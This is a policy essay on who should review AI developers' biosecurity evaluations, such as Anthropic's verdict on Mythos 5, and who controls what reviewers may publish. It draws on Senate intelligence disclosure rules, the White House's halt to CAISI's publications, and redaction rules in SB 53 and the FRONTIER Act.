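Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 has not crossed CB-2. Sceptics about AI would be the wrong people to rely on for that verdict, because they would be inclined to accept it. Biosecurity specialists would be more reluctant, since many have spent years warning that such models are coming and some work for organisations that raise money to prevent it. Their agreement would therefore be worth much more than a sceptic's.

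A panel that judges both kinds of claim therefore needs both kinds of reader, and each reader has to know enough biology to follow the file. If a famous critic of AI can't tell whether a plan would fail, their agreement with the verdict adds very little evidence.

It also matters who chooses the reviewers. In the Senate, each party's leader picks that party's committee members, so the majority can't fill the minority's seats with people who agree with it. A developer that chose its own sceptic could pick the one who was easiest to persuade. Commercial arbitration often avoids this problem by having each side name one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Similarly, an AI developer could name one reviewer, and an organisation with a record of criticising it could name another.

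The developer would reasonably want some say over who reads the most dangerous parts of its evidence. Countries can refuse individual nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A developer could have a similar right to reject someone who failed a background check or had ties to a competitor, as long as it had to give its reason to someone outside the company. Otherwise, it could keep refusing until the critics proposed someone it liked.

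## Who decides what the public is told?

A reviewer who has read the evidence can't vouch for it without the freedom to publish a conclusion. In 1976 the Senate gave its Intelligence Committee a way to publish its conclusions even if the president objects. Outside reviewers at AI companies have nothing as strong, and in June 2026 the White House told the government's own testers to stop publishing.

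### How the Senate can publish a secret

The committee's publication authority comes from section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the resolution that created it. Under the text in the U.S. Senate's *Select Committee on Intelligence* (2020), releasing classified information takes up to five steps:

1. Any committee member can request a vote, and the committee must meet to hold it within five days. A majority has to find that disclosure would serve the public interest.
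2. If the executive branch supplied the information and wants to keep it secret, the committee consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders and then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If he doesn't, the committee may publish.
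4. If he does object, either the committee or the two leaders acting together can refer the dispute to the full Senate.
5. The Senate discusses the dispute in closed session, then votes in public without further debate. It can order publication, forbid it, or leave the final decision to the committee.

The Senate added the consultation with its leaders in 2004. *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), a post on the legal blog Point of Order, suggests this was meant to let the leaders settle a dispute before it reached the president.

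The president can therefore delay a release and force a harder vote, but he can't veto the release. An agency can't make the formal objection for him. This probably discourages weak objections, because a president who certifies a grave threat in writing may later have to defend that judgment, whereas an official can stamp a page "Secret" without much thought.

A hazardous file from an AI developer would get much less protection. Steps 2 to 5 apply only to classified information that the executive branch gave the committee. If the committee subpoenaed Anthropic's trial transcripts, a majority could vote to put them online, and neither Anthropic nor the president would have a formal right to object under section 8. Classified test results from CAISI would go through the full procedure, even if they were less dangerous than the transcripts.

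### How often has Congress used the power?

The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that nobody had invoked section 8 since 1976. Two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Tom Coburn, said they hadn't known it existed. A year later, Point of Order wrote that the full Senate had apparently never voted on a release.

Wyden had a good reason to want such a power. In 2011 he warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but he couldn't tell them what the interpretation was. The public debate he wanted started only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order about the collection of telephone records. Wyden had seen the evidence and his warning was sound, but it was too vague for most people to act on. A reviewer of AI findings who could say only "this worries me" might have the same problem.

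Former senator Bob Graham fared worse in some ways. He had chaired the committee during a congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks, and in July 2003, after he had left the committee, he asked it to release more of the inquiry's report. Its leaders from both parties refused without holding a vote, citing testimony from intelligence officials. Graham could not force a vote because section 8 allows only current members to do so. The government released most of the disputed pages in 2016.

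The power may be useful even when nobody invokes it. Kate Martin, who directed the Center for National Security Studies, told the Anchorage Daily News that it gives Congress a tool for negotiating with agencies. An agency that expects to lose a vote may prefer to agree on redactions. But the threat works only if the agency believes someone might carry it out, and at least two of the people who could have done so had never heard of the power.

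The committee used another kind of leverage to publish its report on the CIA's interrogation programme. In April 2014 it voted to release the summary, but asked the executive branch to declassify it rather than using section 8 itself. The administration returned a redacted version in August. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee and had seen the full text, said the redactions hid key facts supporting the report's findings. She refused to publish until the administration changed them, and the summary came out in December after months of negotiation.

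It is hard to tell how much section 8 contributed to that result. But Feinstein told the public that the missing words mattered to the conclusion, which no outsider could have worked out from the black bars. An AI reviewer could do the same without revealing any of the words.

The House has a similar rule, with a committee vote, five days for the president to object, and a final decision by the full House. Its intelligence committee used the rule in early 2018, apparently for the first time. Republicans on the committee voted to release a four-page memo accusing the FBI of misusing its surveillance powers against a former Trump campaign adviser. The FBI said it had grave concerns about omissions that affected the memo's accuracy. President Trump didn't object, and the memo came out on February 2.

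The committee then voted unanimously to release a rebuttal by its Democrats, but Trump wouldn't declassify it without changes. A redacted version appeared on February 24, so for three weeks the public had only the Republicans' summary of the evidence. An inspector general later found serious errors in the FBI's surveillance applications, which gave the Republicans' criticism some support, but readers in February couldn't judge how strong that criticism was.

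Whoever controls publication can mislead the public by releasing their own account and delaying everyone else's. A panel reviewing AI findings should let each member publish a dissent at the same time as the majority's verdict.

### What can a single member say?

In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a late-night meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, which were still classified. He put the rest into the subcommittee's record and arranged for a private company, Beacon Press, to publish the papers. A grand jury then summoned one of his aides.

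In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected Gravel and his aide for what they did at the meeting, because the meeting was part of the Senate's work. The clause did not protect the deal with Beacon Press. A senator could therefore read a secret AI finding aloud at a hearing without being prosecuted for it, but might be prosecuted for emailing it to a newspaper.

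Congress can still punish members who leak intelligence information. Under Resolution 400, the Senate's ethics committee must investigate such leaks and can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. Senators, unlike House members, take no secrecy oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

These punishments come after the release, and expelling a senator would not make a transcript secret again, so they are a poor defence against a biological hazard. Congress accepts this risk for intelligence because members rarely release secrets, and because their immunity protects them from a vindictive administration. It would be safer to have scientists read the most dangerous pages of a biological file and give members only their verdict. But those scientists would have no legislative immunity, and most would have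 signed a confidentiality agreement with the company.

### The White House and its own testers

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments of AI models. In June 2026, about a week after President Trump signed his order on AI testing, administration officials told it to stop publishing them while they put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those who gave the instruction. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

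The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a good reason to keep some results secret, but the instruction covered all of the centre's public reports, including any that would not have helped anyone do harm.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar point in a letter on June 30. He thought CAISI's published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which would leave officials free to withhold dangerous details. The letter had no visible effect.

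The White House's influence over the centre has since grown. On October 12, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

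On November 8, two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* also found that the centre had no permanent director and still wasn't publishing its research, although members of Congress had started asking why in August. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and if the centre had more money but still couldn't publish, it would be useful to officials without giving the public any more information.

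The centre is easy to silence partly because no law sets out its job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would change this. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but officials could still tell it not to publish unless the law also required publication. The Government Accountability Office was in a stronger position when it tested four chatbots, because it works for Congress. It withheld its prompts, but no White House official could order it to withhold the report.

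### What companies let their evaluators publish

A company that invites evaluators in can decide in advance how much they may tell the public. Charnock and colleagues describe four options for embedded assessments:

- The public hears nothing, not even that a review took place.
- The evaluators announce the company, the purpose and the dates, but no findings.
- They publish a summary of their findings, the access they had and their main doubts.
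- They publish a detailed report with their methods and evidence.

The second option can be worse than it looks, because readers may assume that a company that was reviewed also passed the review. Charnock and colleagues recommend the fourth, with a new report at least every three months. The company would have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The company would also say publicly which recommendations it planned to follow.

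They also consider an exit clause, which would let the company block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. They think this might persuade more companies to take part, but acknowledge that it would let companies suppress bad results.

An invented example shows how useful those dates are. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, 80 favourable and 20 unfavourable. Companies block 15 of the unfavourable ones, and 4 of the favourable ones to protect commercial secrets. The public then sees 81 reviews, of which 76, or 94%, are favourable. If companies could also hide that a review took place, the public would not know that this figure was too high. If they had to announce every review, readers could see that 19 verdicts were missing, and someone who knew how companies usually behaved could work out that about 79% of those were unfavourable.

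Existing arrangements give companies different degrees of control over what is published. Four companies gave METR nonpublic information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell where. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. The investigators discussed the significance of the redactions in their report, which gave readers some protection, but OpenAI had the right to remove much more.

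Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed narrower limits. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, a company could redact information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party. It couldn't redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

This rule is sensible, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal. A finding that a model's biological safeguards don't work is unfavourable, but also commercially sensitive because customers might leave. The rule would therefore have little effect if the company decided which description applied. It works much better when the evaluators can say that a redaction changes what readers would conclude.

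### Redactions under state and federal rules

California's SB 53 already regulates redactions in the safety documents that developers must publish. The FRONTIER Act would do so nationally, with separate rules for a developer's own reports and for those of a government-licensed verifier. The table compares the three sets of rules, using the U.S. House of Representatives bill text for the FRONTIER Act.

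| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act: developer's own reports | FRONTIER Act: verifier's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The same as for its own reports, plus privacy, but without a separate ground for compliance with law |
| Required explanation | The kind of redaction and the reason, as far as the danger allows | The kind of redaction and the reason | The kind of redaction and the reason |
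| Who sees the full text | The developer keeps it for five years, but needn't send it to the state | The developer sends it to a Commerce Department under secretary | The verifier sends it to the under secretary, and the US attorney general can also ask for it |

The federal bill has a major advantage over SB 53 because an official would automatically receive whatever a developer redacted. Under SB 53, a developer could publish a heavily redacted biological assessment without anyone in the state government reading the full version.

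The bill would also let the attorney general, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive reports, complain that a redaction in a verifier's report was too broad. The under secretary would then have 30 days to read the original and decide. State attorneys general come from both parties, so at least a few would probably want to challenge a company that the administration favoured. But the procedure doesn't cover the report a developer publishes when it releases a model, where most biological test results would appear.

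Developers could also delay publishing that report if they released the model only in confidence for security reasons, but they would have to send the report to the under secretary instead. Whether this would apply to a restricted release such as Mythos 5 might depend on the partners' contracts.

Neither law requires anyone to tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusion. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly giving a false impression in their own reports, which might stop the worst abuses. But proving what a company knew is slow, while a reviewer who had read the full and redacted versions could quickly say whether the redactions affect the conclusion.

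The under secretary would also have a conflict of interest, because the commerce secretary, who works for the president, would appoint them. The White House used an informal instruction to stop CAISI, another part of the same department, from publishing. It could pressure an under secretary to accept a redaction in much the same way. The bill also exempts the verifiers' reports and supporting materials held by the department from freedom of information requests, so a journalist couldn't use one to obtain the redacted material.

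### Dividing the decision

Everyone who might control the release of a biological finding has some reason to get it wrong.

| Who decides | Why they might hide too much | Why they might publish too much |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A bad verdict could delay a product or help someone sue | A frightening result can make the product look powerful |
| An evaluator it hired | The developer might not invite it back | Striking findings attract attention and donors |
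| A regulator | It may already have said the model was safe | It may want to justify its budget |
| The White House | The result may contradict its policy | The result may embarrass a company it dislikes |

Giving any one party complete control over what the public is told is risky. Reviewers free to publish everything could misjudge one finding and release a dangerous method, which nobody could then withdraw. But a company with a veto could use that danger as an excuse to suppress a verdict that would cost it money.

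A better rule would divide the decision according to what each part of the finding reveals. Reviewers would control what the public is told about their verdict, their confidence in it, and, in general terms, what is missing and whether it affects the conclusion. The developer could keep hazardous details secret, such as transcripts, plans and the stage of work where the model helped most, even if the reviewers all agreed to release them.

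Disputes would go to a third reader whom both sides had accepted in advance. The developer would have five days to object to a sentence, with written reasons signed by its chief executive, much as the president must sign an objection under section 8. The reviewers would publish the sentence unless the third reader was persuaded that it was dangerous. Hazardous detail, however, would stay secret unless the third reader was sure it was harmless.

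Suppose the reviewers read the five teams' plans and agreed with Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2. They could write: "We agree that the model has not crossed the threshold. We have moderate confidence, because few experts took part. We have left out the plans, which are our main reason for agreeing." An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, but readers would learn that someone had checked the most important evidence and that they couldn't check it themselves.

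If the reviewers thought the gaps in the plans were easy to close, Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to suppress that opinion, and under a veto it could. Under the divided rule, it would have to persuade the third reader that the opinion itself was dangerous. That would be hard, because "easy to close" doesn't identify a gap or a way to close it.

The rule would also help deter developers from calling ordinary facts hazardous. If a developer tried to remove the number of participants from the reviewers' explanation of their confidence, its chief executive would have to sign a letter explaining how that number would help someone build a weapon, which few would want to do.

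A careless reviewer is a harder case, because someone explaining why a verdict deserves high confidence can easily reveal what the model did. The developer has five days to catch this, but only if reviewers can't publish sooner. It would also be safer for reviewers to describe missing material by type, such as "transcripts" or "plans", than by subject, which could show an attacker where to look.

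The divided rule needs legal force to work. Amodei's limits would bind Anthropic only if it put them in its contracts, and a company can usually decline to renew a contract with an evaluator it dislikes. A law could give evaluators the right to publish their verdicts and protect them from being sued for doing so. Without such a law, the contract should at least let evaluators publish what they have already concluded, even after the relationship ends.

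### When the verdict is the dangerous part

The rule fails when the verdict is itself hazardous, which can happen when it is new and narrow. Suppose a developer tested a model for one unusual kind of weapon that few people had considered, and the model passed. The reviewers would control the publication of that result, but nobody should publish it, because it could draw attention to the weapon.

The reviewers could sometimes avoid the problem by reporting only a broad category, such as CB-2, although policymakers would then know less about what to prepare for. If the danger came from a weakness that someone could fix, the reviewers could delay the verdict until a set date, but a new route to a weapon has no date after which disclosure becomes safe.

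The reviewers could also tell a small group outside the company, such as the eight congressional leaders who are briefed on the most sensitive covert operations, whom the Congressional Research Service calls the "Gang of Eight". These leaders would need to know the verdict and what the government should do about it, but not how the weapon worked. This would keep the developer from suppressing the finding, but the public would get no attestation.

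Someone also has to decide when a verdict is too dangerous to publish. If the developer could make that exception alone, it would regain its veto. The third reader should have to agree, and the reviewers could publish a yearly total of withheld verdicts for all developers combined. A rapid rise would suggest that companies were abusing the exception.

Withholding a verdict could still reveal the secret. The reviewers couldn't hide it by publishing a false "not crossed", because readers who discovered one lie would have no reason to trust any other verdict.

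The reviewers could instead withhold some harmless verdicts at random. Suppose 2 models in 100 had hazardous verdicts, and the reviewers also withheld 10% of the other 98. About 12 verdicts would be missing, and each would have only about a 17% chance of being hazardous. But to hide the two hazardous verdicts, the reviewers would have to withhold about ten that the public could safely have read.
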